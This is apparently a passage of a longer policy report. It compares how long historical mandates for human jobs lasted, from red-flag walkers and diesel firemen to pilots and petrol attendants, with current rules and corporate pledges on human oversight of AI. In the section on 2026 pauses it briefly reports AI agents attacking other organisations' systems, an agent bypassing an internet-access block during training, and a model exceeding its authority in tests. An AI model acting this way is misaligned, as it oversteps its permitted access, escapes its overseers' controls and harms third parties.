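Shared risks are more realistic, because the same companies lobby in every capital, the same invention makes every version of the rule expensive, and a repeal in one place helps firms elsewhere argue for the same. A higher authority can also remove many laws at once. In 2019, the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued an order intended to void every state law on minimum train crews, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Another appeals court struck the order down in 2021. It found that the FRA had proposed a minimum of two crew members and then imposed a maximum of one,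 according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*.

Shared risks make it more likely that all five laws survive, but also that all five are repealed. The chance that every jurisdiction repeals its law within thirty years is 7% if the risks are independent and 59% if one event would end all five laws. Shared risks are therefore better if the main concern is that business will move to the first jurisdiction to repeal its law, while independent risks are better if the goal is to preserve human oversight in at least one place.

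The 3% is only an assumption. Several older laws and agreements that kept people in costly jobs show what the real risk depends on.

### Walking ahead of the engine

In 1861, the British Parliament required a crew of two on steam engines that travelled by road. Most of these engines did farm work, and their owners had wanted a clear legal right to drive them between farms. The Locomotives Act of 1865 raised the crew to three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It also set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns.

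The person with the flag had real power because the driver had to stop at their signal. The flag carrier also helped riders get frightened horses past the engine. People had good reason to fear these machines, which could be nine feet wide and travelled on narrow lanes. Some writers claim that railway companies and horse-carriage owners lobbied for the restrictions, but others dispute this.

Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 and let the person walk only 20 yards ahead, although some counties still required a flag. The rule was a small burden for farm contractors, since their engines were slow and already needed a crew. It became a much greater burden once French and German engineers had developed light motor cars. At 4 miles an hour, a car would take two and a half hours to travel ten miles, which made it almost useless.

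Would-be car makers then campaigned against the law. One of them, Harry Lawson, had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895. In 1896, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the walking attendant and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Britain would have lost a new industry if Parliament had kept the attendant for cars. The national flag rule had lasted 13 years, and the attendant requirement 31.

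### Firemen without a fire

The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and watched the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no coal or boiler to tend, but in 1937 US railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on them. The agreement was a labour contract rather than a law, but the union could stop the country's trains if a company broke it.

By 1959, the railways were publicly attacking work rules that they said wasted more than $500 million a year, as Horowitz describes in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. They wanted the right to decide when freight and yard locomotives needed a fireman, but did not seek it for passenger trains. A presidential commission reported in 1962 that firemen in freight and yard service were rarely necessary for safety. It recommended that yard locomotives without a fireman have a dead-man control, which stops the train if the driver becomes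 incapacitated, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

Railway managers put the cost of firemen and other workers they considered unnecessary at $600 million a year. They said they could not survive such costs while competing with barges, lorries and pipelines, The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported. In August 1963, facing a national strike, Congress imposed arbitration in a peacetime labour dispute for the first time. The arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary" and that railways should phase them out gradually, according to Time magazine.

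The firemen's union represented only about 27,800 people, or 4.1% of workers on the largest railways, according to an emergency board's report that the National Mediation Board published online as *PEB 164 Report* (2025). Yet the dispute continued for more than twenty years after the arbitration ruling. When the award expired, both sides went back to court, as the federal judge Corcoran (1970) explains in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*. Under an agreement covering people hired after July 1972, firemen trained to become locomotive drivers, according to the United Transportation Union.

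In 1985, another presidential board concluded that diesel trains could run safely without firemen. It recommended eliminating the remaining 5,000 or so jobs by not replacing people who left, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing*. The number of jobs had fallen from 33,000 to 5,000 in 22 years, or about 8% a year. Meanwhile, drivers who worked without a fireman had won an extra $4 a day. Such payments and slow phase-outs protect workers' incomes and make change easier to accept, but they don't protect human control of trains.

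### Two people on a freight train

US freight train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Today the engineer drives the train, and the conductor is in charge of the crew, talks to dispatchers, and handles breakdowns and other unusual situations.

Regulators became interested in the conductor's job after a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, and the crude oil it carried exploded and killed 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a rule requiring two-person crews in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. It proposed a new version in 2022. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments were in favour, and the rule took effect in June 2024. The FRA argued that a second person could catch errors, apply hand brakes, and take over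 if the driver fell ill. It also pointed out that some trains were now nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022.

The two-person crew rule cost railways little at first because most trains already had two crew members. The FRA estimated the cost at $6.6 million over ten years. Large railways replied that the main cost was the wages they would otherwise save by moving to one-person crews. The Eleventh Circuit found no good evidence for that claim, partly because any railway can use a one-person crew if it shows that this is "as safe or safer".

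Smaller railways face looser rules. They can generally start one-person operations by notifying the FRA, provided the trains carry no hazardous materials, and they can continue older one-person operations even with hazardous cargo.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule on 11 August 2026. According to BLET, a train crew union that now wants permanent protection for both jobs, the government had kept defending the rule after the presidency changed parties. The National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group that opposes the rule, says one-person crews have operated safely and points out in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size. In September, industry groups asked the full court to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*. The rule has survived two years and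 one court case, which is too short a record to show that it could last for decades.

### The third pilot and the second

An airliner of the 1950s might carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. From 1948, US regulators required a flight engineer on airliners that weighed more than 80,000 pounds. In many crews the engineer was also a pilot. Regulators dropped the weight test in the mid-1960s and began to judge each new aircraft by its crew's workload. The pilots' union kept a third crew member in some cockpits through its contracts, until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners.

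Airlines kept flight engineers on older planes, whose controls needed three people. The job disappeared over the next few decades as airlines retired those planes. An airline could not run a three-person cockpit with two people by changing its policy, the way a board could dismiss its loan officers.

Commercial airliners still fly with two pilots. Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to review whether one pilot could fly them, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus expected the technology to be ready on some aircraft by 2025. In June 2025, after years of research, EASA concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. The finding also covered a more modest plan to let one pilot rest away from the controls during part of the flight, Realtid reported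 in *En pilot i cockpit*.

Pilots' unions oppose both plans. According to FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, the German union Vereinigung Cockpit argues that no system can yet replace a lone pilot who becomes incapacitated. It also says radio links are too slow and too vulnerable to attack for a colleague on the ground to take over. Unions also have jobs to protect, but EASA reached a similar conclusion.

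Some recent changes have favored using a second pilot. On 29 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration ended exemptions that had let people fly several models of small Cessna jet alone (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). Auric Air, a Tanzanian airline, announced that it would put two pilots on every flight from November 2026, and told customers this would give them "added confidence and peace of mind" (Thome, 2026, *Auric Air confirms the use of two pilots*). Its statement suggests that airlines sometimes keep a second pilot for commercial reasons.

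If the second pilot costs $250 an hour and the plane carries 150 passengers, removing that pilot would save each passenger only about $3.30 on a two-hour flight. Many would probably pay that to avoid flying with one pilot. The role's survival therefore doesn't show that a law can hold back strong competitive pressure, because a second pilot may still be worth the cost.

### Someone to fill the tank

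New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. New Jersey's lawmakers cited fire safety, but owners of small petrol stations also wanted protection from large new ones that needed self-service to make a profit, according to a pollster quoted in Shore News Network's *How This 80 Year Old Law Will Probably Keep Buc-ees Out*.

The cost to each driver is small. If an attendant earns $20 an hour and serves 20 cars in that time, the service adds $1 to each purchase. A driver who went to another state to avoid it could easily spend more than that on the trip. Station owners can't move their customers elsewhere either. Defenders of the ban on self-service gas now talk less about fire than about jobs and older and disabled drivers.

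Oregon ended its statewide ban on self-service gas in August 2023, after 72 years. It had already relaxed the rule in rural areas and suspended it during the pandemic and several heatwaves, so people had been able to try self-service and see that it was safe. Stations can now let drivers fill their own tanks at every pump in 20 rural counties and at up to half of their pumps in the other 16.

New Jersey still bans self-service gas even though Oregon repealed its ban, so one repeal doesn't always lead to another, at least when drivers can't easily buy gas elsewhere. A New Jersey bill in the 2026–27 session, S1047, would let stations offer self-service but require larger ones to keep attendants on duty between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

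### What separates the survivors

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and "outside competition" means competition from places or industries that the rule does not cover.

| Human role | Outside competition | Saving from removing it | Organised defenders | Fear of accidents | How long the requirement lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ahead of road vehicles | High by the 1890s | Very large for cars | Weak | High at first | 31 years for light vehicles |
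| Fireman on diesel trains | High | Large | Strong | Low | 26 years, then a phase-out of more than 20 |
| Second person on freight trains | Moderate | Small so far | Strong | High after 2013 | In force since 2024 |
| Flight engineer on airliners | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | About 33 years, counting union contracts |
| Second airline pilot | Low | Moderate | Strong | High | Still in force |
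| Petrol attendant in Oregon | Low | Small | Moderate | Low in recent years | 72 years |
| Petrol attendant in New Jersey | Low | Small | Moderate | Low in recent years | 77 years so far |

The two laws that lasted longest protected a cheap service that customers could hardly buy elsewhere. Fear of accidents also helps keep such laws in place, but the bans on self-service petrol remained after most of that fear had faded. Strong unions delayed the loss of railway firemen and flight engineers but did not prevent it. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these four causes, particularly because lawmakers tend to keep a rule longer when it costs little.

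The list also makes mandates seem longer-lasting than they are, because people remember the rules that survived and the few that ended in ridicule. Suppose legislators passed 1,000 mandates in 1949, each with a 5% yearly risk of repeal. About 21 would still be in force in 2026. A writer looking for long-lived mandates would find those 21 and might conclude that such laws are durable, although the average across all 1,000 was 20 years. A fair estimate would start with every mandate that a set of legislatures passed in a given period and follow each until repeal. It would also count rules that stayed on the books after inspectors stopped enforcing them.

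### Leakage and races between regulators

A mandate can weaken without being repealed if the work moves to people it doesn't protect. Mexican train crews used to hand over to American crews at the border, according to the locomotive engineers' union. Two railways now routinely have the Mexican crews bring trains several miles into the United States first, a change that required no repeal. WTOP News' *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews* (2026) reports that, according to the union, Union Pacific was considering having them continue to a railyard further inland, in New Mexico. In July 2026, the US government proposed a firm limit of ten miles. The railways say that stopping at the border gives smugglers a chance to board, so saving on wages may not have been their main reason for the change.

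Freight can also move to a different industry. According to a study the railways cited in the crew-size case, automation could give road haulage an advantage in labour costs. If lorries can drive themselves while trains need two people, some cargo will go by road, and fewer people will oversee freight even if every railway obeys the law.

Governments sometimes loosen their rules to attract business, as South Dakota did with lending. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states any interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota then abolished its limit on interest rates, and in 1981 Citibank moved its credit-card business there from New York. New Yorkers could then borrow, without leaving home, from a bank that New York's limit no longer covered. If the same principle applied to rules requiring human loan officers, a region could keep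 its rule for fifty years while most of its residents borrowed from AI-run lenders elsewhere.

US shipping shows how much exposure to competition matters, even within one country. Since 1920, US law has required American crews on ships that carry goods between American ports. On international routes, shipowners can register their vessels in countries such as Panama or Liberia and hire cheaper crews. American-registered ships now carry less than 2% of US overseas trade. Even the protected coastal fleet has shrunk, partly because cargo has moved to lorries, railways and pipelines.

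Strict rules can spread too. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's limits on car exhaust. Manufacturers did not want to lose a large, rich market, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and other states later adopted California's standards. Firms that already meet a strict standard may support its spread because it puts their competitors at a disadvantage.

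The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies often follow EU rules worldwide, even without a treaty, because they want to sell to Europeans and it is cheaper to make one version of a product. She argues that this happens only when the market is large, its regulators are willing and able to enforce strict rules, and the rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or expensive for companies to follow different rules in different places.

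Human oversight often fails the last condition because companies can provide it in one market and not in others. A carmaker saves money by designing one engine for every market, but a lender can employ officers for European applicants and let AI decide everywhere else. A large market could therefore protect oversight for its own residents without spreading it to other countries. Rules about the AI system itself might spread further. If a large market required every lending model to record its reasons and let a person reverse its decisions, developers might include both features worldwide. Lenders elsewhere could then use those features for oversight, but the rules wouldn't require them to.

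### Presence or power

The jobs in these cases differed in how much power they involved. The person walking ahead of a steam engine could make it stop. A second pilot can question the captain's decisions and take the controls, and a conductor is in charge of the train's crew. A fireman on a diesel locomotive mostly kept a lookout, and a petrol attendant decides little beyond when to stop the pump. The bans on self-service petrol protected a job that involved overseeing almost nothing, and they lasted longer than the rule requiring a person to walk ahead of a steam engine.

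Unions and workers keep many laws requiring human roles in place, but they have more reason to defend the jobs than the power that came with them. A union of loan officers would fight a plan to dismiss its members. It might fight much less hard if the lender kept them all on the same pay but had them sign off on loans without reviewing them.

Mandates can also end by their own terms. EASA and the FRA both ask whether one person would be as safe as two. This test makes sense for trains and aeroplanes, but it protects a human role only until a machine is as safe as the person it would replace. A mandate with the same test would stop protecting loan officers once AI made fewer lending mistakes than they did. If lawmakers want people to keep control for other reasons, such as fairness or accountability, they would have to write those reasons into the law.

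For most office decisions, the diesel firemen are probably the best guide to how long a mandate for human oversight of AI would last. New technology removed most of the need for their job, keeping it was expensive, and customers could switch to competitors that the agreement did not cover. Loan officers have less bargaining power than the firemen, who could stop a nation's trains, so a mandate that relied on that power might end sooner. The second pilot is a better guide for decisions where a mistake could kill many people at once and every competitor faces the same rule.

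If a mandate for a human role followed the same timetable as the firemen's, it would outlast a ten-year transition that began when it did. In a forty-year transition, arbitrators would rule against the human role in year 26. By year 40, at the average pace of the firemen's phase-out, about seven in ten of the jobs would be gone, and the people still in those jobs might have no more control over the AI than a fireman had over a diesel engine.

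## Rules and company pledges on human oversight of AI

Most laws that require human oversight of AI are too new to have a record like that of the rules that kept firemen on diesel locomotives, and some do not apply yet. But lawmakers have already postponed or loosened several of them and tightened others, which is early evidence of how such rules change under pressure.

### Reversing the machine's decision

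The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, including AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, reverse decisions and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

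Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*), but otherwise lets it organise its staff as it likes. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or requires a person to review every case. A lender could argue that officers with two minutes per file comply because they can reverse the AI's decisions, while a regulator could reply that nobody can effectively oversee a loan decision in two minutes. No court has had to decide between these readings, because the duties do not yet apply to lenders.

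The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For the lender with $1 billion in loans, the maximum would be €15 million, far less than the $50 million needed to deter it from dropping its loan officers if inspectors catch one violation in five. With the same chance of detection, a much larger bank would gain by breaking the law if this saved it more than 0.6% of turnover. However, regulators can also order a firm to correct or withdraw a system, which might cost it more than the fine.

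Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover.

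Reviewing decisions only on request is cheap. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, its AI refuses 3,000, and 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review. At $600 each, the 150 reviews cost $90,000, or $9 per application. But loan officers would see only disputed refusals, so they would never see a bad loan that the AI had approved.

European data protection authorities have said that a decision still counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person merely signs off on it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court also made the article harder to avoid by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

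France adopted a version of the rule in Article 22 in 1978, and the EU did so in 1995, long before the GDPR. A legal limit on automated decisions can therefore last for decades, although for most of that time few machines were good enough to make breaking it worthwhile. The limit has begun to weaken. In 2025, the UK changed its version to allow most automated decisions as long as people can ask for human review afterwards, and the European Commission proposed letting firms use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

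California's new law covers only dismissals and discipline. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for either. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The penalty is $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

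The law partly solves the problem of checking whether oversight is real. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so many employers will probably say that a manager made the decision independently.

If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $60, the expected cost of the $500 penalty exceeds the saving from skipping the review when the state catches more than 12% of violations. If the review took ten hours and cost $600, the penalty alone would not deter anyone, even if the state caught every violation. But dismissals are rare. An employer that fires 50 people a year would spend only $3,000 on hour-long reviews, so competition gives it little reason to fight the law.

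Supporters had to narrow the bill before it became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as "overly broad", according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). That version also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom signed the narrower version on 30 September 2026, after it passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. California's labour federation sponsored it, but the law lets unions waive its requirements in their contracts.

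### Prescribers and drivers

US federal law has required a licensed practitioner's prescription for certain drugs since 1951. Anyone who dispenses them without one can face up to a year in prison for a first offence. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The trial excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers.

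Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI works alone. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%, which could still mean almost 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. The check can rule out frequent errors, but it is too small to reliably reveal a rare, dangerous one.

A 2026 California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that another law stops lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI.

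Rules about drivers have also moved in both directions. New York requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, with a fine of up to $150 for a first offence. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature.

In August 2023, California's regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. That October, they suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but let Waymo continue operating without drivers. Governor Newsom also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. He thus accepted an inexpensive human role in dismissals but rejected a costly one in road freight, which fits the pattern among older mandates.

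Waymo's driverless cars still rely on remote staff for advice in unclear situations, although the staff don't steer them. In February 2026, the company told a US senator that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Around half worked in the Philippines.

### Europe postpones its oversight duty

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to AI used in lending and hiring from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

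The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives administrative reasons for the delay: the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, several countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities, and compliance was proving more expensive than expected. The regulation mentions competitiveness as a reason to help firms that must follow several product laws at once, but not as the reason for the delay.

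Opponents objected long before the law passed. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025) rejected any delay and pointed to criticism that industry already had too much influence over the standards. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus* called the Commission's proposals concessions that seemed intended to appease large technology companies and "geopolitical pressure".

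Both explanations could be true. The standards were late, and firms can't easily comply without them. But instead of delaying the duties, as parts of industry had asked, legislators could have kept the date and enforced them gently at first.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The Commission's consolidated text marks every passage the Omnibus amended, and none are in that article. Article 26 still requires competent overseers with real authority, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. A guide by the law firm CMS (2026) describes the main high-risk obligations as generally unchanged.

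Other changes could still weaken the human oversight duty in Article 14. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to release systems early and avoid redesigning them. If developers replaced their lending models every year, few exempt models would be left by 2029. In a slower transition, a private lender might use the same model for ten years without coming under Article 14.

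The Commission can also limit Article 14 for AI in certain products if another EU law protects people at least as well. AI in machinery has moved out of the main high-risk framework, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that machinery law may deal with physical safety but was not designed for all of AI's risks. Its example is AI that affects workers' pace or assigns their tasks.

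Every organisation using AI once had to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus also softened this duty, so organisations now only have to support their staff's learning. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that staff may lack the skill or confidence to challenge AI decisions. This warning applies most to systems outside the high-risk category, because Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk ones.

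### A promise to pause

Companies have also promised restraint that no law requires. These promises mostly cover how they develop AI rather than who approves loans, but they offer a way to see whether a firm will keep a costly practice when its rivals might not.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It promised instead to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

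Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that danger might now grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. The fixed thresholds in the old policy were meant to provide such an alarm. It is also hard to rely on a promise that a company withdraws when keeping it may become a burden.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its pause would not have slowed anyone else. But any company that isn't clearly ahead can make the same argument, and in a close race that includes all of them. OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

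Anthropic was not losing customers at the time. According to Amodei, its revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026. If competition caused the change, it was because the company expected to lose customers later.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, both companies paused some of their work anyway. After its agents attacked other companies' systems in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. After Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the company said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier forms of training for several weeks.

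OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent bypassed a block on internet access during training. It suspended other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

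These pauses show that people at the two companies could still stop costly work. They are weaker evidence that a company will act against its commercial interests, because both firms had just suffered embarrassing failures and another attack could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws. The firms also paused within weeks of each other, so neither gained much of a lead.

Neither company has reported losing customers or revenue because of a pause. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September. These figures are unaudited, and the second comes from unnamed sources. They may not measure the same thing, since they imply a rise of about 75% in under seven weeks. Reuters, citing one source, reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. That was before Anthropic's August announcement, so the figure cannot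 be used to judge any effect on revenue.

The pauses were also too short to have a visible effect. They mainly stopped training, and customers could keep using existing products. If a new model would have raised sales by 10% at a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $154 million, or 0.4% of a year's revenue. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide a loss of that size.

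Regular delays would matter more than a single pause. Anthropic, for example, adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one. If a company otherwise produced a model every 90 days and could do nothing useful during the wait, each model would take 104 days. In ten years it would produce about 35 models, while a rival that never waited would produce about 41. A company could manage one such wait and still find the practice hard to keep up for decades.

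Companies can also copy each other's restraint. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. A company loses little by matching a rival's promise if both keep it, but each has to be able to tell whether the other has.

### Agreements among competitors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that each company remains responsible for the safety of its own AI.

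Under the accord, several leading competitors accepted the same duties on the same day, so an honest auditor would not put any one of them at a disadvantage. But a company that ignored its auditor would face only bad publicity and the president's displeasure, and a later president might not care. Developers outside the accord, including those in China, have promised nothing. The accord also doesn't cover the banks and hospitals that use AI, so a lender could dismiss all its loan officers without breaking any pledge.

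Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The governments agreed to talk but announced no limits on AI development and no requirement for a human role in any decision.

Talks could still make later limits easier to agree on. In Carlsmith's example, each country holds back only while it believes the other is doing the same, and a government that hears promptly about a rival's accidents has a better idea of what that rival is doing. But a channel for reporting accidents works only if governments report failures that make them look weak, and it can't rule out a secret project.

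### What two years can show about forty

A rule's survival through its first few years is weak evidence that it will last for decades. Suppose a law has either a 3% or a 10% risk of repeal each year, and nobody knows which. Its chance of lasting two years, until 2028, is 94% at the lower risk and 81% at the higher one, so surviving that long would barely help to show which risk is correct. Its chance of lasting forty years is about 30% at the lower risk and 1.5% at the higher one.

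An early repeal would be more informative, because it is about three times as likely at the higher risk. But a rule can lose force without being formally repealed. The events in the table would also help show whether people are keeping real power.

| Date | Sign that the rule is holding | Sign that it is giving way |
|---|---|---|
| From July 2027 | California penalises an employer whose managers confirmed dismissals without checking the evidence | Courts accept a manager's signature as enough, or Congress overrides the law |
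| August 2027 | Where the Commission limits Article 14 for products, other laws still let a person override and stop the AI | The other laws require only tests and paperwork |
| December 2027 | Article 14 starts to apply to lending, and a regulator then acts against a lender with nominal oversight | The EU postpones it again, although the standards are ready |
| By the end of 2028 | Utah brings doctors back for any class of drug where the AI makes serious errors | More states drop the doctor without publishing error rates |
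| By the end of 2028 | An AI company delays a model for months and keeps to the delay as customers leave | It ends the delay as soon as a rival releases a similar model |
| By the end of 2028 | The United States and China agree on a limit that each can check | The talks stop, or produce only statements |

The official reason for the first European postponement was that the standards were not ready. A second postponement would be especially informative if the standards were ready by then, and harder to interpret if it happened because they were still late.

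California may also provide better data on whether people are losing their roles. From January 2027, employers there must state in certain mass layoff notices which jobs they are automating and how many people this affects, and the state will publish summaries. The notices won't show whether the remaining staff can overrule the AI.

Even if every rule in the table held until 2028, the rules would have been tested only while removing people from most of these decisions still saved fairly little. In 1937, American railways agreed to keep firemen on diesel locomotives. The agreement cost them little at first, because most American trains still ran on steam in 1939. The railways began their public campaign against it twenty years later.
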